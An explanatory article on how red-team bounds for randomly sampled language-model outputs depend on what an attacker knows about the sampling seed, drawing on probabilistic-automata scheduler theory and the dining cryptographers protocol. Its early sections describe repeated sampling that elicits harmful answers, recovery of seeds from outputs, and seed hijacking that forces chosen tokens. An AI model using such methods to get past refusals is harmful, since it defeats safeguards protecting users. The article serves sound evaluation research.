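# Should red-team bounds on randomly sampled AI outputs assume that the attacker knows the random seed?

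## What can an adversary know about a random choice?

Chatbots and other systems built on language models usually give different answers when asked the same question again. The model computes how likely each possible next word is, and the software running it picks one at random. Developers and outside testers check the safety of these systems by red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find out how it fails. Because the answers vary by chance, testers measure how often an attack succeeds. They would like to turn that rate into a bound, which is a guarantee that no attacker will succeed more than a stated fraction of the time. Whether the guarantee holds depends partly on what the attacker knows about the system's random choices.

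A model can give a harmful answer to a particular prompt in 1 run out of 1,000 and refuse in the other 999. Such prompts are common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most probable next word, but 74.0% drew at least one harmful answer over 10,000 random answers per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge decided what counted as harmful, and over 10,000 tries even a rare misjudgement would register as a harmful answer, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

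A tester who finds the 1-in-1,000 prompt might report that "the attacker succeeds with probability at most 0.1%". That takes a good deal for granted:

- The judge is right about what is harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), different evaluation procedures gave sharply different success rates for the same 5,000 answers.
- The attacker sticks to this prompt. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings can shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.
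- The attacker tries once. Over 1,000 independent attempts the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%.
- The attacker cannot tell in advance which run will be the harmful one.

The last assumption is easy to miss. An attacker who could tell would wait for the right run and succeed every time.

### How a language model picks a token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes the probability that this token comes next, given the prompt and the text so far. The sampling software then has to choose one token in line with those probabilities. (In "greedy" decoding it just takes the most probable token, and chance plays no part.)

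The textbook method lays the probabilities end to end on the interval from 0 to 1, so that each token owns a segment as long as its probability. The computer draws a number *u* between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains *u*. Suppose the prompt leaves the model with three candidates for the first token of its answer:

| Token | Probability | Segment |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 0.600 | 0 to 0.600 |
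| "I" | 0.399 | 0.600 to 0.999 |
| "Sure" | 0.001 | 0.999 to 1 |

If *u* = 0.4217, the number falls in the first segment and the answer begins with "Sorry". A draw of 0.7350 gives "I", and only a draw of 0.999 or more gives "Sure". Suppose, for simplicity, that the model always refuses after "Sorry" or "I" and always complies after "Sure". Then the 1 in 1,000 chance is the length of the last segment. After the first token is picked, the model computes new probabilities for the second, the software takes another draw, and so on to the end of the answer. The draws are the only source of chance. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, the same draw with the same segments always picks the same token.

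Many serving systems use a second method. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that graphics processors are poorly suited to adding up probabilities one after another, and that treating all tokens in parallel is faster. The software therefore draws a random number *q<sub>j</sub>* for each token *j* from the exponential distribution with mean 1, and picks the token with the largest ratio *p<sub>j</sub>*/*q<sub>j</sub>*, where *p<sub>j</sub>* is the token's probability. If the three random numbers are 1.20, 0.50 and 0.90, the ratios are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.001, and the software picks "I". "Sure" is picked only if its random number is tiny compared with the others, which happens exactly 1 time in 1,000. This is because *q<sub>j</sub>*/*p<sub>j</sub>* is an exponential variable with rate *p<sub>j</sub>*, and the chance that a given exponential variable is the smallest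 of several is its share of the total rate.

*Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander et al., 2026) reports that llama.cpp and HuggingFace Transformers use the segment method, while vLLM, another popular serving program, uses the ratios. *DiFR* (2025) describes vLLM's method as adding Gumbel noise to the model's raw scores, which is the same as the ratio rule after taking logarithms.

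### Draws, generators and seeds

A *draw* is the outcome of one random choice, such as the number *u* above or one token's *q*. Sampling software typically gets its draws from a *pseudorandom generator* rather than from physical noise. The generator is a deterministic program that turns a short starting value, the *seed*, into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Anyone who knows the seed and the generator can compute every later draw.

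For a given model, prompt and settings, the draws nearly fix the text too. They don't fix it completely because, as *DiFR* notes, numerical noise in the model's scores can change the sampled token even when the seed is identical. In the example, if that noise moved the boundary between "Sorry" and "I" from 0.60000 to 0.60001, a draw between those two values would give a different token, and the rest of the answer might also differ.

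Working backwards from text to draws is harder. Someone who reads "Sorry" learns only that *u* lay between 0 and 0.600, and needs the model's probabilities to learn that. A token with probability *p* reveals log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits about its draw, or about 0.7 bits for "Sorry" and 10 bits for "Sure". Most tokens in ordinary text are fairly probable, so most reveal little. Under the ratio method, a token shows only that its ratio beat the rest. Any one token leaves its draw mostly undetermined, but a long answer supplies hundreds of such clues, and Mächtle and colleagues have combined them to recover 32-bit seeds.

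### Fresh and persistent randomness

How long a draw stays in use also matters. A system with *fresh randomness* makes new draws for each request, while one with *persistent randomness* draws once and reuses the result across many requests.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) base their advice to people who test defences on this difference. They argue that a defender may keep something secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system, as with randomness that the system chooses afresh for each input. A fixed random vector added to every output fails this test because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed output.

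An attacker can learn about random choices that a program keeps reusing, even when no single output reveals them. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, describe an attack on a classic program that estimates the size of a huge table of counts (the sum of their squares) without storing the table. The program picks random plus and minus signs at the start and keeps them, but the attacker never sees them. The attacker adds an item, checks the new estimate, and leaves the item in only if the estimate has jumped. Over time, the data line up with the hidden signs. With *n* possible items, the true value never exceeds *n*, while the estimate grows in proportion to *n*<sup>3/2</sup>. For a million items, the estimate is too high by a factor on the order of a thousand.

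A seed can stay in use even when every request gets new draws. If a server seeds its generator only once, at start-up, that seed determines the draws for all later requests.

### Five adversaries

The five adversaries below all know the system's program and the probabilities it samples from. Real attackers often know less, but security engineers follow Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule that a defence should stay safe when its design is public, and rely on secrecy only for small, replaceable items such as keys. The five differ in what they know about the draws. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists randomness among the things a threat model may reveal or withhold, and distinguishes knowing the random values themselves from knowing only their distribution.

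| Adversary | Past draws | Future draws |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | Knows nothing; it fixed all its actions before the first result | Knows only the distribution |
| Output-only | Knows what the outputs give away, usually a range for each draw | Knows only the distribution, unless the outputs have given away the seed or a reused draw |
| Full-history | Knows every value, and the system's internal state | Knows only the distribution |
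| Seed-aware | Can compute every value | Can compute every value |
| Seed-choosing | Can compute every value | Sets them |

The *oblivious adversary* comes from the study of online algorithms, programs that must answer each request before the next one arrives. *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1994) defines it as an adversary who writes the whole sequence of requests in advance, using only the program's description. Albers writes in *Online algorithms* that the crucial question about any stronger adversary is whether it may see the outcomes of the program's earlier random choices.

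An *output-only adversary* sees the random choices only through their effect on the outputs. *Dynamic Algorithms Against an Adaptive Adversary* (Beimel, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which a program must always have a string ready that is not on a banned list, while the adversary keeps adding strings to the list. Suppose the program picks one long random string at the start and gives it as every answer. An oblivious adversary has practically no chance of banning that string, but an output-only adversary sees it in the first answer and bans it on the next move. Someone who talks to a chatbot through an ordinary interface and rewords the prompt after each refusal is also an output-only adversary.

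*The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* (Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues, 2022) describes what amounts to a *full-history adversary*. In each round, the adversary moves first. The program then draws fresh random bits and answers, and the adversary sees the answer, the bits and the program's whole internal state. The adversary therefore learns any persistent randomness as soon as the program draws it, including the hidden signs in Woodruff and Zhou's example, which an output-only attacker has to work out item by item. But it must choose each move before the program draws that round's fresh bits.

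An attacker who knows only the sampler's past choices can already make a sample unrepresentative. Woodruff and Zhou describe a sampler meant to produce a representative sample, which keeps each incoming number independently with a fixed probability. The attacker first sends 0.5. It then sends a higher number if the sampler kept the last one and a lower number if the sampler dropped it, each time choosing the midpoint of the remaining range. At the end, the sample is certain to consist of the smallest numbers in the stream, even though the attacker could not predict any of the sampler's choices. A *seed-aware adversary* could do more, because it would know before the start which positions the sampler would keep and could put any numbers it liked there.

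Seeing past draws does not help an adversary with the 1-in-1,000 prompt, so long as each draw is fresh. Even after a full-history adversary has watched 999 draws, the chance that the next one lands above 0.999 is still 0.001. A seed-aware adversary can calculate that the next draw will be 0.9993 and send the prompt at that moment. Ben-David and colleagues observe that adapting to a deterministic program gains an adversary nothing, because it can already foresee all the program's moves, and a known seed makes a randomised program equally predictable. Their example is a computer that must choose which of *K* pages to drop from its fast memory. Against an oblivious adversary, the best randomised rule loads on average at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K* times as many pages as perfect hindsight would require, which is about 5.2 times as many for 100 pages, whereas no deterministic rule can guarantee less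 than 100 times as many.

In practice, a full-history adversary can become seed-aware more easily than the table suggests. Ajtai and colleagues assume that new random bits arrive from outside after each move. If the bits instead come from a pseudorandom generator whose current state the adversary can see, the adversary can run the generator forward and becomes seed-aware. Cryptographers treat protecting past outputs and protecting future outputs as separate problems. *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), a standard of the US standards agency NIST, requires "backtracking resistance", which means that a generator's current state gives no knowledge of earlier outputs. Someone who has stolen the state can still compute future outputs until the system reseeds the generator with new randomness that the thief does not learn.

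A *seed-choosing adversary* can select a favorable random draw instead of waiting for one. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack that takes over the source of random numbers inside the software and makes a model produce tokens the attacker chooses.

### What a bound is

A bound is a statement about the worst adversary in a stated class. If 𝒜 is the class, a bound of ε means that

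Pr[*A* succeeds] ≤ ε for every adversary *A* in 𝒜,

where the probability runs over the system's draws and over any randomness in the adversary's own strategy. Beimel and colleagues state their guarantees in this form: the program must give valid answers with high probability "for any Adversary" that chooses its moves from past outputs.

A measured success rate describes one attack, so, sampling error aside, it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case rate. Carlini and colleagues illustrate how little random testing can show about rare failures. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Sampling error can also be large, since one harmful answer in 1,000 runs, an observed rate of 0.1%, is compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate as high as 0.56%.

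Each adversary in the table can imitate the weaker ones by ignoring part of what it knows, at least where all the randomness comes from the one seed. A bound that holds against full-history adversaries therefore also holds against output-only and oblivious ones, but a bound that holds against a weaker adversary need not hold against a stronger one. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the tester's 0.1% holds for anyone who sends this prompt once and cannot predict a fresh draw. It fails for a seed-aware attacker who can choose when to send the prompt. The claim should therefore state which class of adversary it covers, and someone has to decide which class is fair. Researchers who study probabilistic automata, which are models of systems that mix random steps with open choices, had to make that decision long before language models existed. They call their adversary the scheduler.

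## Why hide random choices from a scheduler?

Roberto Segala and Nancy Lynch introduced the "simple" version of the probabilistic automaton in a 1994 paper at CONCUR, a conference on concurrent systems (systems whose parts run side by side). Lynch (2025), in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, recounts that the paper later won a Test-of-Time award from the conference. Segala's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Modeling and Verification of Randomized Distributed Real-Time Systems* (1995), developed the theory at length.

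### Automata and schedulers

Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2007), in *Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler*, define a simple probabilistic automaton by four components:

- a set *S* of states
- an initial state *q* in *S*
- a set *A* of actions, which are labels such as "flip" or "send"
- a set 𝒟 of transitions (*s*, *a*, *μ*), each of which leads from a state *s*, through an action *a*, to a probability distribution *μ* over next states.

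A state may have several possible transitions, and the model does not specify which one happens. Researchers call this choice "nondeterministic", which here means unspecified rather than random. Once a transition is selected, the next state is drawn at random according to *μ*.

A scheduler is a function *ζ* that assigns to every history one of the transitions available in its last state. A history is a finite sequence *s*<sub>0</sub> *a*<sub>1</sub> *s*<sub>1</sub> *a*<sub>2</sub> *s*<sub>2</sub> … *s<sub>n</sub>* of the states and actions so far. Because the history contains every state, it also contains the result of every random choice up to that point. The standard scheduler is therefore a full-history adversary. A scheduler "sees" a coin toss if its selection may depend on the result. The standard scheduler does not see future tosses, since they are not in the history.

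Segala lists three things that open choices can represent: the relative speeds of concurrent processes, the behaviour of users and the outside world, and the freedom a specification leaves to its implementers. A chatbot has open choices of the second kind, because the model determines the probability of each token but not which prompt arrives next.

### Why a bound covers every scheduler

One of Segala's examples is a device with two coins. The fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2 and the unfair one with probability 2/3. The device flips one of them and beeps if it lands heads. The model doesn't specify which coin the device flips, so it doesn't determine a single probability of a beep.

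The probability is undefined until we fix a scheduler. Fixing one turns the automaton into an ordinary random process, a tree of histories in which every branch has a probability. In the coin example, the probability is 1/2 under a scheduler that selects the fair coin and 2/3 under one that selects the unfair coin. If a user picks each coin with probability 1/2, it is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 7/12.

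Without a scheduler, one can still give the range. For an event *E*, verification looks for

max<sub>*ζ*</sub> Pr<sub>*ζ*</sub>[*E*] and min<sub>*ζ*</sub> Pr<sub>*ζ*</sub>[*E*],

where *ζ* runs over all schedulers. If *E* is bad, such as a leaked secret, the designer wants the maximum to be small. If *E* is good, such as a delivered message, the designer wants the minimum to be large. This is the same kind of bound that a red-teamer would like to state, with "every scheduler" as the class of adversaries.

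The maximum probability of a beep is 2/3, and the minimum is 1/2 if we assume that the scheduler keeps going. Without that assumption the minimum is 0, because Segala allows a scheduler to stop at any point, including before it flips a coin. So researchers were restricting schedulers even where nobody had a secret to protect. A common requirement is fairness, which means that every process keeps getting turns.

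Proofs take the worst case over schedulers rather than an average because nobody has a probability distribution over the relative speeds of computers or the intentions of users. Covering all schedulers also avoids relying on designers to guess the worst case, which they do poorly. Segala warns against proofs that contain the phrase "now the worst thing that can happen is the following", and reports finding an error of this kind in the timing analysis of a published algorithm by Pnueli and Zuck.

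Letting the scheduler choose randomly usually makes no difference. Segala proves this for a broad class of properties. Intuitively, a randomised scheduler is a mixture of deterministic ones, so it cannot do better than the best of them, just as 7/12, the average of 1/2 and 2/3, is less than 2/3.

### A scheduler that sees too much

Requiring a guarantee to hold for all schedulers can also lead us to reject a system that works. Segala gives a toy protocol in which two processes compete for two resources. Each process repeatedly tosses a coin to choose a resource, takes that resource if it is free, and then gives it back.

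If the scheduler can see the coin tosses, it can let the first process toss and then pause it. The scheduler then runs the second process repeatedly until that process holds the resource the first one has chosen. When the first process resumes, its resource is taken and it has to start again. To stay fair, the scheduler must limit how long the first process waits. Suppose it allows the second process 10 tries in the first round, 11 in the second, and so on. The chance that all the tries miss is 2<sup>−10</sup> in the first round, and the chances for all rounds add up to 2<sup>−9</sup>, or about 0.2%. With a probability of at least 99.8%, the first process never gets a resource, although it takes infinitely many turns.

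Now suppose the scheduler fixes the order of turns in advance. The second process holds at most one of the two resources at a time, and which one it holds is independent of the first process's latest toss. Each of the first process's attempts therefore succeeds with probability at least 1/2, and with probability 1 one eventually succeeds. Segala adds that it is enough to hide any toss that a process has made but not yet used. The scheduler may see older tosses.

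The difficulty is worse in security, where the random choice may itself be the secret. In an example from Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, a receiver picks one of two senders with probability 1/2 each, accepts a message from that sender over a private channel, and publishes the signal "ok". The signal is the same whichever sender is picked, so an outsider should learn nothing about who sent the message.

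Add two attackers who wait for the "ok". The first attacker publishes the letter *s* on receiving it, and the second publishes *t*. There is only one "ok", so only one of them can receive it, and the model leaves open which. Consider this scheduler:

- if the receiver picked the first sender, deliver the "ok" to the first attacker
- if the receiver picked the second sender, deliver the "ok" to the second attacker.

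Anyone who reads *s* now knows that the first sender sent the message, and anyone who reads *t* knows that the second did. An observer's chance of naming the sender has risen from 1/2 to 1. Yet neither attacker learned anything, because both run fixed programs that would react the same way whoever the sender was, and the "ok" carries no information. All the information passed through the scheduler's choice of recipient.

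If the scheduler could not see the pick, it would deliver the "ok" to the first attacker with some probability *r*, the same for both senders. The published letter would then be independent of the sender, so the system would be anonymous. In practice, the leak could happen only if whatever delivers the "ok" had access to the receiver's private choice. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi conclude that the standard definition of a scheduler leaves no way to represent a truly private random choice. They report that this issue was one of the main topics of a panel at the 2006 Computer Security Foundations Workshop.

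### Tossing the coin early or late

If a coin toss is private, it should not matter when it happens, so long as it happens before anyone uses the result. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi test this idea on two processes:

- The late-coin process receives a number, 0 or 1, and then tosses a coin to decide which of the two it will accept.
- The early-coin process tosses the coin first and then receives the number.

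Each process succeeds if it receives the number it accepts. The surroundings offer both a 0 and a 1, and the scheduler chooses which one the process receives.

In the late-coin process, the scheduler must choose which number to deliver before the coin toss. The coin matches either number with probability 1/2, so the maximum probability of success over all schedulers is 1/2. In the early-coin process, the result of the toss is already in the history when the scheduler chooses, so it can always deliver the number the process will accept, and the maximum is 1.

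If the scheduler cannot see the toss, both processes succeed with probability 1/2. Suppose it delivers 0 with probability *r*. The early-coin process then succeeds with probability *r*/2 + (1 − *r*)/2 = 1/2. The difference between 1/2 and 1 therefore comes entirely from letting the scheduler see the coin.

This matters to people who verify systems, because they want to replace a component with an equivalent one and keep their proofs. Lynch describes meeting the same obstacle in work with Segala and Frits Vaandrager that was not specifically about security. They found that a description of a component's outward behaviour stays valid inside larger systems only if it exposes "too much" of the component's internal branching. Lynch attributes this to schedulers that use knowledge of what has happened inside a component, and writes that avoiding the problem seems to require restricting such schedulers.

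Even a private coin toss cannot always be moved to the start of a process. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi exclude processes that the system copies repeatedly, because a toss inside the copied part happens anew for each copy (fresh randomness), while a toss moved to the front happens once for all of them (persistent randomness). Suppose an attacker guesses a coin's value without seeing it, but learns whether each guess succeeded. Two guesses give at least one success with probability 3/4 if the process tosses again each time, but with certainty if it keeps the first result, because the attacker can try 0 and then 1.

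A seeded generator resembles the early-coin process. If a modeller describes a chatbot as a program that picks a random seed when it starts, the seed is part of the state, so the standard scheduler knows it. If the modeller instead writes a new random step for every token, the scheduler cannot predict the next draw. The two chatbots look the same to a user who cannot see the seed, provided the generator is good, but their worst-case bounds differ because the modeller put the random step in a different place.

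### The dining cryptographers

The best-known protocol that fails under an unrestricted scheduler is one that David Chaum published in 1988. Three cryptographers have finished dinner, and either one of them or an outsider, whom Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi call the master, has arranged to pay. The cryptographers want to know whether the master is paying. If one of them is paying, the other two do not want to find out who.

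The three cryptographers are Ana, Ben and Cleo. Each pair tosses a fair coin that the third person cannot see, so everyone sees two of the three coins. Each then announces "agree" if those two coins match and "disagree" if they differ, except that a cryptographer who is paying announces the opposite. An even number of "disagree" announcements means the master is paying, and an odd number means one of the three is.

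The rule works because each coin affects two announcements, so the number of mismatches around the table is always even when everyone answers truthfully. If one person reverses their answer, the number becomes odd.

| Payer | Coin Ana–Ben | Coin Ben–Cleo | Coin Cleo–Ana | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Master | heads | tails | heads | agree | disagree | disagree |
| Ana | heads | heads | tails | agree | agree | disagree |
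| Ben | heads | tails | heads | agree | agree | disagree |
| Cleo | heads | heads | heads | agree | agree | disagree |

The last three rows show why the payer stays hidden. The announcements are identical, and only the coins differ. The three coins have eight equally likely results. For any given payer among the three, exactly two of these results produce "agree, agree, disagree" (the one in the table and the one with every coin turned over), so the probability of these announcements is 2/8 = 1/4 whoever pays. Garcia, van Rossum and Sokolova (2007), in *Probabilistic Anonymity and Admissible Schedulers*, state more generally that every pattern of announcements with the right parity has probability 1/4, whichever cryptographer is the payer. Hearing the announcements therefore does not change the odds of who paid. The other diners can't tell who paid either. Cleo sees two coins, but she would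 need to see the third to know whether Ana or Ben reversed an answer.

The protocol leaves the order of the announcements open, so in the automaton the scheduler chooses it, using a history that includes the payer's identity. The scheduler can make the payer speak first. An observer who knows this rule can identify the payer from the order alone.

Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi's slides, *Hiding sensitive information from the scheduler*, express the failure as a difference between two probabilities. Under the payer-first scheduler, the sequence in which Ana announces "agree", then Ben "agree", then Cleo "disagree" has a probability above 0 if Ana is paying (1/4 if the other two speak in alphabetical order). Its probability is 0 if Ben is paying, because Ben would have spoken first. Anonymity requires the two probabilities to be equal under every scheduler, so the protocol does not guarantee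 anonymity. Garcia and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a scheduler that makes the payer speak last.

Some earlier analyses counted only which announcements people made and ignored their order, which lets the dining cryptographers pass without changing the scheduler. But Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi point out that this fix does not generalise. It does not help the system with the single "ok", where the leak comes from who receives the signal rather than from the order of several signals.

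### Too strong, and when that is the right strength

The "ok" system and the dining cryptographers fail in the same way. Each makes a secret random choice, and the scheduler later selects from options that are the same whatever the secret is. Outsiders can tell which option was selected, so a scheduler that sees the secret can always encode it in the selection. Any protocol with this structure fails a secrecy test that covers all schedulers, however well designed it is. The structure is very common, because it only takes two messages that can arrive in either order.

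The unrestricted test therefore rejects protocols that are secure in every real setting where whatever makes the open choices cannot learn the secret. A protocol that passes is also secure against weaker schedulers, but one that fails may not be vulnerable to any attack that someone could carry out.

The standard scheduler controls the open choices and also knows the random ones, but control doesn't require that knowledge. Someone attacking a chatbot has a lot of control, because they write the prompts and decide when to send them, but they may not know any of the random draws. Garcia and colleagues see the scheduler's knowledge of the random choices as the problem. They consider it reasonable to treat the scheduler as an adversary, but think it should act only on what a real adversary can observe.

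However, an analyst who rules out schedulers that depend on who is paying could miss a real leak. In their slides, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi suggest that the dining cryptographers result may be a verification problem, where the method cannot confirm that a sound protocol is sound, or a security problem, because realistic attacks can exploit order and timing. In their example, the payer needs more time to work out what to announce. If people speak as soon as they are ready, the payer tends to speak last, as in the scheduler that Garcia and colleagues used. Nobody has to be malicious, and nobody but the payer has to know the secret, because the delay itself depends on it.

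Covering all schedulers is the safe choice when an attacker controls order and timing and may know the secret state, or when order and timing may depend on that state for ordinary physical reasons. It is safe only within the limits of the model, which assumes that the scheduler cannot foresee future draws. Before dismissing a failed test, it is worth checking what the scheduler that caused the failure had to know, and whether anything in the real system could give an attacker that knowledge. In the "ok" system, the delivery network would need access to the receiver's private choice, which is far-fetched if the receiver's machine is sound. With the dining cryptographers, a payer who is slow to speak is enough. The simplest fix is to agree on a speaking order before dinner, so that the scheduler no longer chooses it, although an observer with a stopwatch might still notice who hesitates.

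Where the leak is implausible, researchers can instead let the scheduler keep its control but hide some information from it. They have done this with labels, tasks and "admissible" schedulers, which differ in how much they hide.

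## How is a scheduler kept from seeing random choices, and at what cost?

The standard scheduler sees every past coin toss but no future ones. Researchers have weakened it in several ways. A quick test for each is the early-coin process, which tosses a coin to decide between 0 and 1 before the scheduler delivers a number. A method that hides the toss should lower the maximum probability of success from 1 to 1/2.

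### Labels

Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi write the scheduler as a small program that runs alongside the system. Every step the system can take has a label, and the scheduler can refer to steps only by label. Its program might be "run *l*, then join *l*<sub>1</sub> with *l*<sub>2</sub>", where joining two labels makes a sender and a receiver exchange a message. The program may also contain alternatives, such as "join *l*<sub>1</sub> with *l*<sub>2</sub>, or if that is impossible, join *l*<sub>4</sub> with *l*<sub>3</sub>". Alternatives let the scheduler react to the result of a random toss, because that result can determine which labels are available.

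One of their examples is a stripped-down version of the system with the single "ok". A process tosses a coin and then sends a signal, which is the same whichever way the coin lands. Two receivers are waiting, and only one of them can get it. With a fair coin, and with words in place of their symbols, the process is

*l*:(*l*<sub>1</sub>:send +<sub>1/2</sub> *l*<sub>1</sub>:send) | *l*<sub>2</sub>:receive.*P* | *l*<sub>3</sub>:receive.*Q*

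The vertical bars separate parts that run side by side, +<sub>1/2</sub> is the coin toss, and *P* and *Q* stand for whatever the two receivers do next.

The scheduler first runs *l*, which tosses the coin. Whatever the result, there is now one sender, labelled *l*<sub>1</sub>. The scheduler can join *l*<sub>1</sub> with *l*<sub>2</sub>, so that *P* follows, or with *l*<sub>3</sub>, so that *Q* follows. Adding a fallback to its program doesn't help. If the program is "join *l*<sub>1</sub> with *l*<sub>2</sub>, or if that is impossible, *l*<sub>1</sub> with *l*<sub>3</sub>", the first option always works, so the same receiver gets the signal after heads and after tails.

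Now suppose the sender has the label *l*<sub>4</sub> after tails. The program "join *l*<sub>1</sub> with *l*<sub>2</sub>, or if that is impossible, *l*<sub>4</sub> with *l*<sub>3</sub>" delivers the signal to the first receiver after heads and to the second after tails. Anyone who sees which receiver got the signal then knows how the coin landed. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi prove that if all labels are different, labelled schedulers are as powerful as standard ones. A modeller can therefore hide one toss from the scheduler and leave the rest of the system fully visible to it.

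A label can be repeated only if every instruction from the scheduler still picks out at most one possible step. In the example, *l*<sub>1</sub> can appear twice because the two copies belong to different results of the toss and are never available together.

Shared labels can also hide the contents of a message. A receiver that can accept several values has one step for each value, and if all these steps carry the same label, the scheduler can deliver the message without learning which value it contains. In Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi's model of the dining cryptographers, the coin results and the master's instructions are sent this way. They prove that under every scheduler, each sequence of announcements has the same probability whichever of the three cryptographers is paying. The scheduler can still choose any speaking order, but it can't make the order depend on the payer. When the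 master's decision is left open rather than made at random, they add a second scheduler that makes only this choice and does not cooperate with the first.

Labels still allow any attack that relies on public messages or on steps with different labels. Their weakness is that they depend on the modeller's judgement. If a payer takes longer to answer, an accurate model would need an extra step with its own label, and a modeller who omits that step removes a real leak from the model.

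### Moving a private toss

With labels, it no longer matters when a private toss happens. Suppose a system contains a process that tosses a coin and continues as *P* with probability *p* and as *Q* otherwise. A second system tosses the same coin at the start, then runs a copy of the first with either *P* or *Q* in place of that process. Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi prove that no test, meaning a process that runs alongside the system and may signal success, can tell the two systems apart. For every test and every scheduler of one system, some scheduler of the other gives the same probability of success. The late-coin and early-coin processes therefore both have a maximum of 1/2.

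The theorem has four conditions:

- The labels in the surrounding system all differ from one another and from the labels in *P* and *Q*. The authors call such labels "fresh".
- The surrounding system does not replicate the part that contains the toss.
- The two copies of the surrounding system carry the same labels, so the scheduler cannot tell from them which copy is running.
- In each copy, *P* or *Q* comes after a silent step, and this step has the same label in both copies.

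One of their examples shows why the last condition is needed. The scheduler chooses between two options. Option A succeeds with probability 1/2. Option B depends on a private toss: with probability 0.1 it contains a step that is certain to succeed, and with probability 0.9 it is empty. If the toss comes after the choice, the scheduler does best by taking option A, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success. If the toss comes first and there is no silent step, the scheduler can take option B when it contains the step and option A when it is empty, which raises the probability of success to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.55. With the silent step, option B looks the same in both cases, and the maximum returns to 1/2. Hiding the result of a toss therefore also means hiding any difference it makes to what the scheduler can do.

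### Tasks in a fixed order

Canetti, Cheung and colleagues go further in *Task-Structured Probabilistic I/O Automata* and use a scheduler that sees nothing. They group a system's actions into tasks. For example, "send the first message" might be one task, containing a separate action for each possible content of the message. A task schedule is a list of tasks fixed before the system starts. When the system reaches a task that has no possible action, it skips it. At most one action from each task can be possible in any state, so the list and the random draws together determine everything that happens.

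A task schedule is an oblivious adversary, which makes it much weaker than a real attacker who reads messages and reacts to them. Canetti and colleagues therefore model the attacker as a separate component of the system, such as the network that carries everyone's messages. This component sees what the others send it and decides the order in which to deliver messages, but it does not see the other components' internal states, so it is an output-only adversary. The task schedule only has to settle details that should not affect security, such as which of two parties tosses its coin first.

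The full version by Canetti, Cheung and colleagues (2013) contains a toy protocol with an attacker of this kind. A sender draws two random bits, *b* and *s*, then announces *b* to the attacker and keeps *s* secret. It also sends messages to receivers 0 and 1, and each returns an acknowledgement. All of these messages pass through the attacker. If receiver *b*'s acknowledgement reaches the sender first, the sender reveals *s*. The attacker can therefore learn *s* with probability 1 by waiting until it knows *b* and then delivering receiver *b*'s acknowledgement first. If it had to fix the delivery order in advance, it would learn *s* only half the time.

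A fixed list leaves room for this because the system skips any task that isn't ready when its turn comes. Suppose "deliver acknowledgement 0" comes before "deliver acknowledgement 1" on the list. If *b* is 1, the attacker isn't ready to deliver acknowledgement 0 at its turn, so acknowledgement 1 arrives first. The list still has some influence. If "reveal *s*" comes between the two deliveries and *b* is 1, the turn to reveal comes before any acknowledgement has arrived, and the sender reveals nothing. Under that list the attacker learns *s* with probability 1/2. A protocol has to be secure under every task schedule, so this protocol counts as insecure.

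In the early-coin process, a fixed list delivers the same bit first whatever the coin shows, so the maximum is 1/2, as it should be. The method can still represent leaks from the system's own timing. Suppose a paying cryptographer needs one extra step before announcing, and the list gives all three cryptographers a turn to speak, then allows the extra step, then gives everyone another turn. The payer will speak last, even though whoever wrote the list didn't know who was paying. The method excludes only leaks in which the order of tasks was chosen with knowledge of the secret.

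Canetti and colleagues used the framework to verify a protocol for oblivious transfer, in which a receiver obtains one of a sender's two bits without the sender learning which. They also report a result by Nagao and others, who used tasks to compare three kinds of cryptographic channel. The three are equivalent in a purely probabilistic model, but only under a very specific subclass of schedulers once the model includes open choices.

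### Histories that look alike

Labels and tasks restrict what a scheduler can express. A modeller can also keep the standard scheduler, a function from histories to steps, and rule out the functions that use forbidden information. Garcia and colleagues take the general form of such a rule from Segala's thesis. The modeller decides which histories count as equivalent and which steps count as equivalent, and a scheduler is acceptable if it always responds to equivalent histories with equivalent steps.

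The details depend on what counts as alike. Garcia and colleagues call a scheduler *ξ* admissible if, for any two histories *π*<sub>1</sub> and *π*<sub>2</sub>,

trace(*π*<sub>1</sub>) = trace(*π*<sub>2</sub>) and last(*π*<sub>1</sub>) ~ last(*π*<sub>2</sub>) together imply *ξ*(*π*<sub>1</sub>) ≡ *ξ*(*π*<sub>2</sub>).

The trace is the history's sequence of actions without the states, and last(*π*) is the state in which the history ends. Two states are "bisimilar", written ~, if for every step either can take, the other can take a step with the same action and the same probabilities of reaching bisimilar states. The sign ≡ means that two steps match in this way.

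This works well for the dining cryptographers. If Ben is paying instead of Ana, and the coin they share shows the other side, both still make the same announcements, because the change of payer and the change of coin cancel out. Cleo's announcement doesn't depend on either change. The scheduler has to treat these two states alike, so it cannot single out the payer. Garcia and colleagues use this exchange in their proof that the protocol is anonymous.

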